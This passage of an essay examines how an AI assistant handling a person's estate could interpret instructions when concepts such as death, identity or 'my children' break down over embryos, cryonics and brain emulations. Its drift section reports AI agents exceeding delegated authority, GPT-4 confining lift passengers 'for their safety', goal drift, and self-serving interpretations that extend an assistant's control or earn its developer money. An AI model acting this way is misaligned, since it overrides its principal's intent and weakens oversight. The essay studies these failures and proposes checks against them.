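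That order was a good example of a reversible hold, because it left every outcome open and placed little burden on anyone but the patients. They waited almost fourteen months for a final decision, growing older while their embryos stayed frozen. In February 2026 Morgan ruled for the patients in 14 of the 15 cases. "It is surely consent that is important, not consent by an immutable date," she wrote, as quoted by Dodgson (2026) in *High Court ruling saves fertility patients’ chance of parenthood*. The regulator HFEA said in *Court judgment handed down in group consent case* that it had not opposed any of the applications.

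Storage can also fail physically. In a 2009 case that Mullock and Romanis (2023) discuss in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, a hospital failed to preserve sperm for several men whose medical treatment might make them infertile. The Court of Appeal treated the sperm as the men's property so that the law could recognise their loss, but it couldn't restore their chance to use that sperm to have children.

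### Trusts for people in cryonic preservation

Cryonics companies freeze people after legal death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Some of their customers leave money in a "revival trust" for the person who wakes up. The lawyers who write these trusts face nearly the same question as Ana's assistant, and they mostly avoid answering it.

Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes two approaches to planning for revival. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer, regards a revived person as legally different from the one who died, partly because people can't be the beneficiaries of their own trusts. His documents give a "trust protector" the power to decide whether revival has happened. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner, regards the two as the same person. She makes each client write down what would count as revival.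 Some insist on having all their memories, some would accept a clone, and others don't care about having a body if a computer runs their brain.

Hoyt's requirement seems more useful for an assistant to copy, because a protector without instructions could only guess. Combining the two would be better still. Ana could write down what would make an emulation count as her and name someone to judge whether a particular emulation meets that description.

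Her choice of decider can also change the calculation. If naming one raised the chance of an answer from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of keeping the scan would rise from −1 to 11. But this works only if the decider will have evidence to learn from, such as what emulations remember and whether they still care about the same people. A decider who tossed a coin would end the wait without making the scan any more likely to be used well.

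The main danger is that whoever holds the option won't last. Arizona lets trusts continue for 500 years and Florida for 1,000, much longer than most companies survive. Max More, a former chief executive of the cryonics company Alcor, reported in Alcor's *Cryonics* (2020) that only one of seventeen documented preservations up to 1973 has lasted. The man's relatives maintained his body for years before Alcor took over in 1982. If Ana's scan had the same one-in-seventeen chance, the 15 units would shrink to less than 1. Keeping the scan is worth 4 units only if the company has at least a 27% chance of still having it when the answer comes.

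Later companies have done better, although Alcor's finances were once in danger. According to Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* (2011), 641 of its 944 members had arranged less money than a preservation then cost, because Alcor hadn't required existing members to increase their funding as prices rose. By 2010 Alcor was spending 5% of its patient-care fund each year, a rate it later called unsustainable. An unexpected bequest then doubled the fund. Alcor's position has since improved, and in 2021 it reported net assets of $20.6 million in its *Consolidated Statement of Financial Position*.

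Customers have little protection if something goes wrong. Laurence Pilgeram had a contract with Alcor to preserve his whole body "no matter how damaged". After he died in 2015, Alcor kept only his head, and the rest of his body was cremated. Mullock and Romanis think that under English law a family in this position could probably get some money back. But they expect a court to award only nominal damages for the lost chance of revival, because revival is so speculative. The customer, who has the most to lose, is dead and can't complain. Ana should therefore choose someone in advance to check on the company and give them the right to move the scan elsewhere.

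### Who pays for the wait

Delay usually favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement. While Ana is on the ventilator, waiting means treating her as alive, which disadvantages her children. The OECD similarly notes that postponing action on climate change avoids spending that can't be recovered but also allows irreversible warming.

Revival trusts create the same conflict. *Revival Trusts* (All About Estates) warns that these trusts could lead to costly disputes with heirs whose inheritance they reduce. The assistant itself may gain from delay, since it stays in charge of Ana's money until the question is settled.

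The assistant can reduce the unfairness by holding only the disputed money and giving the interest to whoever wins. If the disputed 300,000 dollars earned 4% a year, a two-year wait would add about 24,000. That would compensate a daughter who would have saved the money, but not one who needed it for university. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later. The assistant could lend such a daughter part of the disputed money, provided she could repay it if she lost. No arrangement is neutral for the ventilator, so the best the assistant can do there is get a decision quickly.

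### Whether an act is reversible

An act is reversible only if someone could later restore what matters, so people who disagree about what matters may also disagree about which acts are reversible. The OECD notes that a forest can grow back and look the same but have a different ecology. A walker might say that the forest had returned, while a botanist would say it was gone for good. Similarly, suppose the assistant deletes an emulation of Ana but keeps the scan it came from. Someone who thinks Ana is a pattern of information may say that a new copy would restore her, but someone who thinks she is a particular continuous stream of experience will say that the deletion killed her.

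The assistant can partly deal with this by calling an act reversible only if it is reversible under every plausible reading. By this test, holding money in a bank account is reversible and deleting the emulation is not. Somebody still has to judge which readings are plausible, but that takes less judgement than deciding which one is true.

Even an act that passes may not stay reversible. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos are children under the state's wrongful death law, and Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers who plan for cryonics are considering what this could mean for their clients. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) describes patients and clinics in several states as confused and worried about such laws. A couple may freeze embryos expecting to be able to discard them, and find years later that the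 law no longer allows it. An assistant that stores Ana's scan should therefore store it where she would keep the most control, and watch for changes in the law.

### Wishes for finality

Viktor asked his assistant to burn his letters unread. Locking them in a vault would keep every option open, including the option of reading them. The formula doesn't justify this, because an option has value only if the person would want somebody to be able to use it, and Viktor wanted to make sure nobody could read the letters.

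One of the British embryo cases shows how hard this can be. A couple had asked their clinic to destroy an embryo, but the clinic kept it by mistake, Today's Family Lawyer reports. When they later wanted to use it, Morgan refused because they had never agreed to storage and so had no consent to renew. She called their request "a change of consent", according to Progress Educational Trust's *High Court allows patients to keep frozen embryos, eggs and sperm*.

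The mistake had preserved an option that the couple came to want, but if clinics always waited before destroying anything, no patient could rely on a request for destruction. A short delay that the patient knows about and accepts would be a better way to catch second thoughts. It wouldn't help Viktor, because he can't change his mind. If his assistant is unsure whether "letters" covers his emails, it can seal the emails for a few weeks while it looks for evidence of what he meant, but it should burn the paper letters now.

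### The running emulation

Storage works for money and for a scan that nobody has started, but less well for an emulation that is already running and asking for its allowance. The assistant can't pause, run or restart the emulation without taking some view of what it is. If it is conscious, pausing it against its will may wrong it, even if it later resumes without noticing a gap. If it is only a program, pausing it harms nobody, while running it at 1,000 dollars a month takes money from Ana's children. Restarting it later from the original scan, instead of resuming it, would lose everything it had learned since the scan.

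The assistant can accept that the emulation might be able to suffer without deciding whether it is Ana. It could keep the emulation running cheaply for up to two years, without giving it control of Ana's money, while a court considers its claim. That would cost each of Ana's two children 12,000 dollars. If the emulation agreed to a pause, the assistant could save its exact state and spare them most of that expense. The assistant should tell the children that this approach isn't neutral between the readings, because it rests on the judgement that protecting a possible person's interests for a limited time is worth 12,000 dollars from each of them.

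Waiting would have been easier before anyone started the emulation. If Ana has a scan made, she should say whether the company may run it while its status is unsettled.

### When to stop waiting

An assistant that waits indefinitely has in effect chosen whichever reading the delay favours. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a stopping rule for business investment, which is to commit only when waiting costs more than the information it brings is expected to be worth. If the 4 units for Ana's scan cover ten years of storage, each year costs 0.4. An answer is worth 30, so another year is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.3% chance of bringing one. A lower chance might still justify waiting if, for example, a court were due to hear a similar case the following year.

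People are bad at estimating chances that small, so Ana should also set some conditions in advance:

- **A deadline.** For the scan, this might be ten years after her death, or earlier if the storage money runs out. For the disputed inheritance it should be much shorter, as with the legal limits on inheritance by children conceived after a parent's death. The British cases suggest that the deadline shouldn't take effect until someone has confirmed that the decider knows about it.
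- **A named decider.** This should be someone who gains nothing from either answer or from the delay, with a successor in case they die first. House has been working with Alcor on committees that would replace their own members over time, which makes sense for a trust meant to last centuries but seems excessive for ten years.
- **A default.** Victoria Haneman, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, recommends that revival trusts name a charity to receive the money if revival proves impossible. The article then asks who would decide that it was impossible. A default that takes effect on a fixed date avoids this problem, because nobody has to prove that the answer will never come. Ana's could be to delete the scan and give any unspent storage money to her children.

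The default may need to be different when the person can't respond. Under the British rules, a patient who ignores both notices loses the embryos. But if she dies or loses the capacity to decide before the renewal period ends, the law doesn't count her silence as withdrawal, and her consent can last another ten years. If Ana is due to decide about her frozen eggs in March and has a stroke in February, her assistant should likewise keep them for a further fixed period while it looks for evidence of what she wanted.

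## How freedom to interpret can lead an AI away from the person's intent

Deadlines and named decision-makers can settle a few large questions, but an assistant that runs Ana's affairs for years will interpret her words hundreds of times without consulting anyone. It has interpretive latitude, the freedom to choose among readings that her instructions don't rule out, and it has more of this freedom when new technology breaks her concepts. The danger is that its readings may drift, moving gradually away from what Ana would endorse.

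### What chooses the reading

When Ana's words no longer determine what the assistant should do, its choice may depend on something that has nothing to do with her. Suppose the assistant's developer charges her 50 dollars a month, and her emulation outlives her body. If the emulation counts as "me" and lives on the full 900,000 dollars, the developer keeps a customer for another 150 months and earns 7,500 dollars. If training had rewarded the assistant for keeping customers, it could favor this interpretation without anyone at the company having planned it.

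Training can also favour some readings more directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when written principles conflict or leave something open, the ranking of a model's answers is left largely to annotators and training algorithms. He et al. measured the resulting preferences. They gave five models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, and looked at cases where narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts. Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultures. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios.

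These errors are hard to detect because the chosen reading is usually defensible. Ana could use the wording to show that the assistant had misread a clear instruction, but when the wording allows two readings, the assistant can argue reasonably for either, whatever actually led it to choose.

### Convenient readings and bigger roles

Some readings take less work to carry out. The assistant already has bank details for the two children Ana raised, so it can divide the estate in an afternoon if "my children" means only them. If the phrase also includes the baby, the assistant has to find her guardian, open an account and perhaps go to court. The easier reading might be correct, but taking less work doesn't make it more likely to be what Ana meant.

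Other readings of a request give the assistant more to do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents. In 261 of them, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. "Find me some eggs" can mean "tell me where they are" or "get them". The count doesn't show how common such failures are, because it includes only incidents that somebody publicised.

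A broad reading of a rule can also give an AI power over people. Researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It let them out only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. This was one conversation with an old model, but it shows how much can depend on the way an AI interprets "harm".

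The assistant could expand its reading of Ana's phrase "run my affairs" more slowly. It might begin by paying bills, then choose her investments because they affect whether she can pay the bills, and later decide which relatives' messages she needs to see, because some relatives ask for money. Each step is a small extension of the one before, though Ana might have refused the last if the assistant had proposed it at the start.

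### Small changes that add up

Suppose the assistant revises its notes on Ana's wishes ten times, always working from the latest version. If each revision independently keeps 95% of what she would endorse, the final notes keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assistant instead works from her original words each time, every version is one revision away from them and keeps 95%.

Real losses don't follow this formula exactly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited documents and then reversed their own edits. One task was to split a set of accounts into files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect editor would have restored the original every time. The table compares the measured results after ten round trips with what would have remained if each trip had lost the same share as the first.

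| Model | Intact after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

The damage slowed, perhaps because the models damaged the most fragile parts of the documents first. The 60% figure may therefore be too pessimistic, but even the best of these models lost about a fifth of a document, which is still a lot.

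Rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. One report listed lung disease as a possible cause of extra empty space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase made it the definite cause. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If an assistant summarises its notes often enough, "Ana may think of the emulation as herself" could become "Ana thinks of the emulation as herself" without anyone deciding to change it.

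Agents that work for long periods have to summarise their earlier work, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed successfully, replaced part of the working record with a summary, and had models try to finish the tasks from there. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5% of the time.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) looked for the cause of such failures by tracing 35 failed runs by an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna. In 29 of them, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 of those, the entry had restated the task with a different meaning. One user had asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the film list, so the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

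The agent could see the user's original instruction throughout these runs, so keeping Ana's exact words may not be enough if a confident paraphrase is stored with them. To fix this, Min and Chen checked every entry in each new summary and deleted those that no outside source supported, such as plans and interpretations the model had added itself. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. They had to repeat the clean-up because the model wrote about four new unsupported entries each time it summarised.

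### When the person learns the word from the assistant

Ana can correct her assistant's drift only if her own understanding hasn't drifted with it. Suppose that for a year the assistant's messages treat her and her emulation as one person, saying things like "On Tuesday you asked me to renew the lease" when the emulation asked. If the assistant then asks her whether the emulation is "me", she may say yes because of those messages, however carefully the question is worded, and her answer will look like independent confirmation.

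Such influence isn't always wrong, and it is hard to tell when it is, because Ana may have come to know the emulation well and changed her mind for good reasons. The assistant can at least keep disputed words out of both its everyday messages and its questions, for example by writing "the emulation asked me". It can also show her any way her answer differs from what she said before the scan.

### Tests of consistent interpretation

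Some US judges have asked language models what ordinary people mean by a word, so researchers have tested whether the answers change with the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" or by asking whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

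This exaggerates the problem for current assistants. Most of the models were small, the best known was GPT-4, and the researchers recorded a one-word answer without letting the models reason first. Some of the wordings would confuse people too. GPT-4 did better than the total suggests, giving the same verdict for at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions from real cases, repeating each question word for word and using the most predictable settings. Even then, a model sometimes favoured different sides on the same question.

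A model can also be consistent but useless. Three of the 15 models each gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes when asked the plainest version of the question.

The insurance disputes resemble concept breakdown fairly closely. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's output strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of the people surveyed did. The case involves no new technology, so it tests an unusual use of familiar words more than a change in the world.

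A study of Thai bar exams is a closer comparison in another way, because the rules didn't cover one of the points examiners had to judge. According to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the three human examiners split between two coherent readings, while the 26 AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the one most of the examiners preferred. Anyone who saw only the AI judgments would have thought the question was settled.

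### Tests of goal drift

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps to its goal over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told models managing a simulated investment fund either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then pushed the models towards the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget an agent put into shares that suited its assigned goal than it did without the pressure. Agents given a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced the drift considerably.

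Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

Training also affects which instructions an agent abandons. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming requests and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule put security ahead of speed, the model mostly obeyed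 it.

In most of these experiments the instruction was clear, so they measured disobedience rather than interpretation. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the right action was always fairly obvious. In a more relevant comparison, the fund's manager had to use its whole budget, but some versions of the instruction left out that this included shares it already held. GPT-5-mini drifted under the vaguer version but not the explicit one. Menon and colleagues suggest that a model in this position may be genuinely unsure, or may choose the interpretation that suits its existing preferences. The results don't show which explanation is right, and someone observing Ana's assistant would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

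### How the law limits interpreters

Courts have long had to trust interpreters whose choices they can't fully check, and one response is to prescribe a method. Under a textual approach, interpreters look for what the words would mean to a reasonable reader. Under a purposive approach, they look for what the rule was meant to achieve. The textual approach leaves them less room, since anyone can look up the words. A purpose is easier to stretch, as when the judge in Martin B.'s case wrote "bloodline" although his trusts showed only a wish to treat two families equally. Courts that favour the text still allow exceptions, such as when no reasonable person could accept the result (the absurdity doctrine).

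The models became more consistent when He and colleagues told them how to interpret rules, using 12 different approaches. Many of the 12 helped with some rules, but few helped with a rule about acting only for humanity's benefit. Ana should probably still tell her assistant which approach to use. That would make the assistant more predictable, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had understood her.

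Courts also follow their earlier decisions. It is risky for an assistant to treat its own past interpretations as precedent, because small errors can accumulate and it has no appeals court to correct them.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with ambiguous instructions more directly. In *Ireland v Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872, a merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from Mauritius, allowing 50 tons more or less if that helped to secure a suitable ship. His agents sent about 400 tons. He had to accept the sugar because the order was ambiguous and the agents had read it reasonably and in good faith. A century later, in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank*, the English Court of Appeal added that when an ambiguity is obvious, an agent who has time may need to ask before acting. An assistant that can reach Ana in seconds will usually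 have time to ask, so it can rarely rely on a reasonable guess as the sugar agents did.

The strictest limits apply when an instruction can no longer work. The doctrine of cy-près lets a court redirect a charitable gift only after a problem arises with its original purpose. Under Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres*, that purpose must have become "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful", and the court may then apply the money in a way consistent with the giver's charitable purposes. The section follows a model law from 2000, which Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls the most important revision of this power since the nineteenth century.

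These conditions mean that a trustee can't redirect a gift merely because there is a better use for it. Ruth's hospital still has plenty of human patients, so her trustees couldn't use cy-près to spend the fund on emulations. They would have to show that "human" already included emulations. An assistant could likewise show that the established reading has failed before looking for the nearest alternative. "Wasteful" is the weakest of the four conditions, because an assistant could apply it to almost anything it found inconvenient. Under the statute, though, a court makes that judgement rather than the trustee.

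### The case against literalism

Sticking to a person's literal words can also defeat what they wanted. If Viktor's assistant burned the box of paper letters and left fifteen years of his messages with the chatbot company, it would have followed his note literally but probably not done what he wanted. That reading also required the least work, so taking instructions literally doesn't stop an assistant from choosing the reading that is most convenient.

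When a concept has broken down, there may be no literal reading to follow. An assistant that says it is taking "my children" literally may mean the people who share Ana's DNA or the people she gave birth to. Either way, it has chosen one feature over another, and calling that reading literal hides the choice.

Models may interpret too literally as well as too freely, and the direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model acting as a judge cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and never mentioned policy. Human judges given the same case cited precedent in 61% and policy in 16%. A study by He and colleagues, however, found a preference for broad readings.

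One advantage of literalism is that its mistakes are predictable. Ana could learn how her assistant reads instructions and word hers accordingly, and its reading of a word wouldn't change from year to year. So it seems reasonable for the assistant to follow the words where they clearly apply, and to justify its choice more carefully where they don't.

### Checks for an assistant

The assistant should keep Ana's exact words and the known facts separate from its interpretations. When a new question arises, it should answer from the words and facts alone. It can then compare that answer with its old interpretations and explain any difference. It can also ask itself the question in several wordings, and treat the question as unsettled if the answer changes.

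For a large decision, a second interpreter should see Ana's words and the facts, but not the first answer or the assistant's notes. A model that reads another's history may continue its drift, as Menon and colleagues found. The second interpreter should preferably be a person, because the Thai result suggests that another model, even from a different company, might agree with the first only because they share a blind spot. If only a model is available, the assistant can ask it for the best case for a different reading.

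The assistant should need more evidence for interpretations that favour itself. Before adopting one that keeps it in charge for longer, expands its powers or earns its developer money, it could require support from something Ana said or wrote. Nearly every interpretation favours the assistant in some way, since even one that ends its job saves it work. The stricter test should apply to those that extend its control or earn its developer money, because Ana would find those mistakes harder to notice and undo.

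The assistant should also record the readings it rejected, and why. Its stated reasons may not be the real ones. *Judge AI* reports that sympathy for a defendant seems to influence human judges, who avoid mentioning it. But a record of the choices is useful even if the explanations aren't. Suppose twenty questions come up in a year, each with two equally good readings, one of which gives the assistant a bigger role. Someone who reviewed the decisions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. But if the assistant had chosen the bigger role 17 times, Ana would have good reason to worry, because 20 flips of a fair coin give at least 17 heads only about once in 780 attempts.

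## Whether an assistant can avoid the philosophical work

Checks on drift can show that an assistant has interpreted Ana's words badly, but they don't tell it how to interpret them well. It would be convenient if it could do that without any philosophy, since philosophers have argued about death and personal identity for centuries without agreeing. There is a short argument that it can't:

1. When one of Ana's words breaks down, the assistant must either act on her instruction or refrain.
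2. Either choice adopts a reading, at least in effect.
3. The way people used the word before doesn't settle which reading is right.
4. Choosing a reading therefore requires a judgement about what mattered in the concept.
5. That judgement is philosophical.

Premise 1 is trivial. Premise 2 is about what the assistant does, whatever it believes. If it keeps paying for Ana's ventilator, it treats her as alive, even if it has no opinion about whether she has died. The premise has exceptions, because sometimes every reading leads to the same act.

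An objection by the philosopher W. V. Quine supports premise 3. He thought that asking what would make someone the same person in unprecedented circumstances assumes that words have a force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit (1984) quotes this objection in *Reasons and Persons* and replies with a story about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some readers think this is the fastest way to travel, and others think it is a way of dying. Parfit argues that these strong reactions reveal beliefs about ourselves, not about our words. If so, Ana's reaction to the story would be useful evidence of what she cares about, and her past use of "me" doesn't supply that evidence. Parfit's reply therefore doesn't refute premise 3, and it helps with the judgement in premise 4.

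Anthropic found something similar in language models. Researchers gave one model documents that explained a liking for certain cheeses by their affordability, and gave another model documents that explained it by pro-American values. They then trained both models on the same examples of cheese preferences. Because the examples fitted both reasons, the models extended the preferences differently.

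### What makes the judgement philosophical

Premise 5 depends on what philosophy is. Carlsmith describes it as, among other things, the way people extend their concepts beyond familiar cases. For example, philosophers may propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test this against the case of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Ana's assistant does much the same when it considers whether "my children" covers the baby from her stored eggs, though it has less time and must use its answer to divide money.

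Carlsmith wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, and avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. In his example, people who start from the same values could extend them differently and disagree about whether scientists may experiment on pigs. They may still care a great deal that an AI extends their values the way they would, even if they can't describe how they do it. Carlsmith therefore suggests that teaching an AI to do this may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

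This raises the problem of whose way of doing philosophy to teach. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argues that much human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers seem to have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce all of them, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable. An assistant that serves only Ana has an easier choice, because it should reason in her way, but it has to find out what that way is. Another reader of the essay warns against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy. If Ana reasons from a few religious principles and distrusts her reactions to particular cases, an assistant that balances the two will reach conclusions she would reject.

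Carlsmith says an AI needs both the capability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it that way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, so he worries more about the disposition. An assistant might correctly predict how Ana would extend "child" if she thought about it, yet apply a neater definition of its own. A simpler version of this gap already exists. The models in Su and Cardie's study could usually recognise an ambiguous question but hardly ever asked what the user meant.

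The capability may not arrive in time, however. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, rates current models' answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. That may be good enough for Ana's estate, which needs careful reasoning more than original ideas. Dai worries that AI systems could overtake people at most things and still lag in philosophy, because human feedback is slow and expensive and there is no agreed standard to check it against. Carlsmith accepts that philosophy is unusually hard to check. No later event will show whether the emulation was Ana, the way events eventually show whether a forecast was right.

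One proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, is to build AI systems that reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers, and trust the one that does best to answer the rest. This might fail for questions about values, because good reasoning from a wrong starting point can still lead to a wrong answer.

Training could also weaken the disposition. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training an AI to serve people may suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, because that reasoning could lead it to doubt that it ought to serve them. This is speculative, and Ana's assistant can divide an estate without considering whether it ought to serve people. A milder version of the problem seems more likely to affect her. An assistant trained to reassure its users might avoid telling Ana that the word "me" no longer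 has a clear meaning.

### Christiano and Dai on what people want

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment may seem to let an assistant avoid this philosophical work, because it requires only that the assistant try to do what Ana wants. In the discussion under *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano applied the same idea to changes in values, saying that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how those values change.

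Dai objected that this seems to assume there are no moral truths independent of what people want. Mathematicians want true beliefs, so their preferences about how their beliefs should change are only guesses about how to reach the truth. If values are like that, an AI that follows someone's preferences about how their values should develop may help them adopt mistaken values. Dai thought Christiano's wording made the problem sound easier, and failure less serious, than they might be.

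Christiano answered that the problem is no easier without moral truths. People can be wrong about what they want even in simple matters, such as what they want a robot to do next, because the answer may depend on facts they don't know. They can be just as wrong about how they want their values to develop. Someone who believes in moral truth can also have a preference for reaching it. If anything, Christiano thought, moral truths would make the problem easier by giving people something to check their values against.

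Dai then imagined a user who plans to discover their true values by a certain method and asks an AI to help. Dai argued that if such values exist, the AI could judge the method unreliable and warn the user, but if they don't, it could check only whether the user really wanted to use that method. Christiano replied that this takes "want" too narrowly. If a helper fails to mention something that would completely change your mind, we would ordinarily say the helper has made a mistake. An AI that tries to give people what they want in this fuller sense would therefore also warn the user.

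Christiano seems right that a good assistant would behave much the same on either view of ethics. But his answer still requires the assistant to work out what a person "wants", which is the hard part. Suppose Ana plans to decide whether her emulation is "me" by spending a month alone with it. Before the assistant can warn her that this is a bad method, it has to judge which ways of changing one's mind are good, which Christiano doesn't deny.

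Much of the remaining disagreement was about priorities. Christiano thought changes in values were an important problem, but guessed that work on them was about ten times less cost-effective than work on AI systems' motives. Dai thought the two risks were comparable. Even if Christiano is right about what researchers should do first, Ana's assistant still has to handle the case in front of it.

### Testing the ways out

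Taking Ana's words literally works where they clearly apply, but those cases require no philosophical judgement. Where it is unclear what counts as a "child", the assistant could use a dictionary, but that would leave the judgement to an editor who knew nothing about Ana's eggs, and the dictionary might list several senses. Ana could choose a literal reading herself, perhaps because she prefers predictable mistakes to clever guesses, and she would then have made much of the judgement. If the assistant chooses it for her, it has to judge what she would want.

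An assistant cannot avoid the philosophical work by doing nothing. Suppose Ana is on the ventilator and the assistant freezes her account, so that it neither pays for her care nor divides her estate. If she is alive, the assistant has stopped supporting her when she most needs it, and if she is dead, it is withholding her children's inheritance. Freezing the account is still a choice that someone could ask the assistant to justify, even if it may look more neutral than continuing to pay 6,000 dollars a month.

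Ana has the best claim to make the judgement, which is a good reason to ask her whenever she can answer. The assistant still has to do some of the philosophical work, because a case may be too complicated to explain or too urgent to discuss, or her answer may depend on how the question is worded. After a brain scan, the assistant also has to decide whom to ask, and "let the principal decide" is little help if Ana and her emulation both claim to be the principal.

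An assistant that defers to the law leaves the judgement to legislators and judges. This is usually sensible for "die" but less so for "my children", and the assistant must still judge in each case whether the law addresses Ana's question. Courts also tend to rule only after a dispute, so the first assistants that have to decide whether to pay emulations may have no ruling to follow.

Predicting Ana's verdict would replace some of the philosophical work with a factual question, but perhaps not all of it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the truth about some subject depends on people's attitudes, an AI should find it easier to discover, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. But even perfect predictions might not settle Ana's case. Suppose she would accept the emulation as herself if she first talked to it for a month, but reject it if she first read the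 case for animalism. The assistant would have to judge which preparation was better. Prediction therefore leaves the assistant less to judge, but removes the need for judgement only if Ana would give the same answer after any sensible preparation. A formal map from an old model to a new one has the same limitation, since someone has to defend the weight it gives to the emulation.

Keeping options open also leaves the assistant less to judge, because most of the estate is no longer in dispute if it holds back only the baby's possible share. But the assistant must still decide which readings are plausible enough to protect. Suppose Ana also had ten frozen embryos. If the assistant protected a reading that counted each embryo as one of her children already, it could safely pay the older two only about 69,000 dollars each. After the Alabama ruling on embryos, the assistant can't dismiss this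 reading as nonsense, so it has to judge that Ana didn't mean it.

Developers could also leave the judgement to another AI system. A reader of *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests having some systems do philosophical research, others plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others simply follow instructions. Ana's assistant might then send hard cases to a system that specialises in philosophy. It would still have to recognise which cases are hard, and current models often proceed without noticing them.

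### Skill without theory

People with no interest in philosophy often handle broken concepts well. An experienced nurse may know what to say to a family beside a ventilator without a theory of death. This is an objection to premise 5, because it suggests the judgement is a practical skill.

Anthropic takes a similar view in *Claude's constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in its "ethical practice". The company hopes that Claude, like people, can try to be ethical without first settling hard philosophical questions.

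Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some indirect evidence on this question. It describes attempts to stop a model from misbehaving in invented scenarios, such as ones where it could sabotage a competing AI. Training on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include deliberation about the model's values and ethics reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well although it looked very different from the test. Anthropic concluded that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

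Blackmail and sabotage are easy to recognise as wrong, so these results are only weak evidence about cases where a person's concepts break. They do suggest that good behaviour carries over to new situations better when a model also learns the reasons for it. Those reasons needn't amount to a theory, since the judge in Martin B.'s case didn't need a theory of descent to work out the purpose of the trusts.

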